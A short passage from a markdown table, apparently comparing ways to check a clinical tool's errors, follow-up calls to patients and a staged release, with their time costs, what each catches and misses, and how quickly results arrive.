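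| Follow-up calls | 25 hours for 299 completed calls, plus unanswered ones | Patients who got worse or went elsewhere | People who don't answer, and slow diseases | Eight days at Penda |
| Staged release | 25 hours for 500 cases | Common errors, before wide use | Rare errors, and changes after the early stages | Before treatment in the first stage, about a day later in the second |
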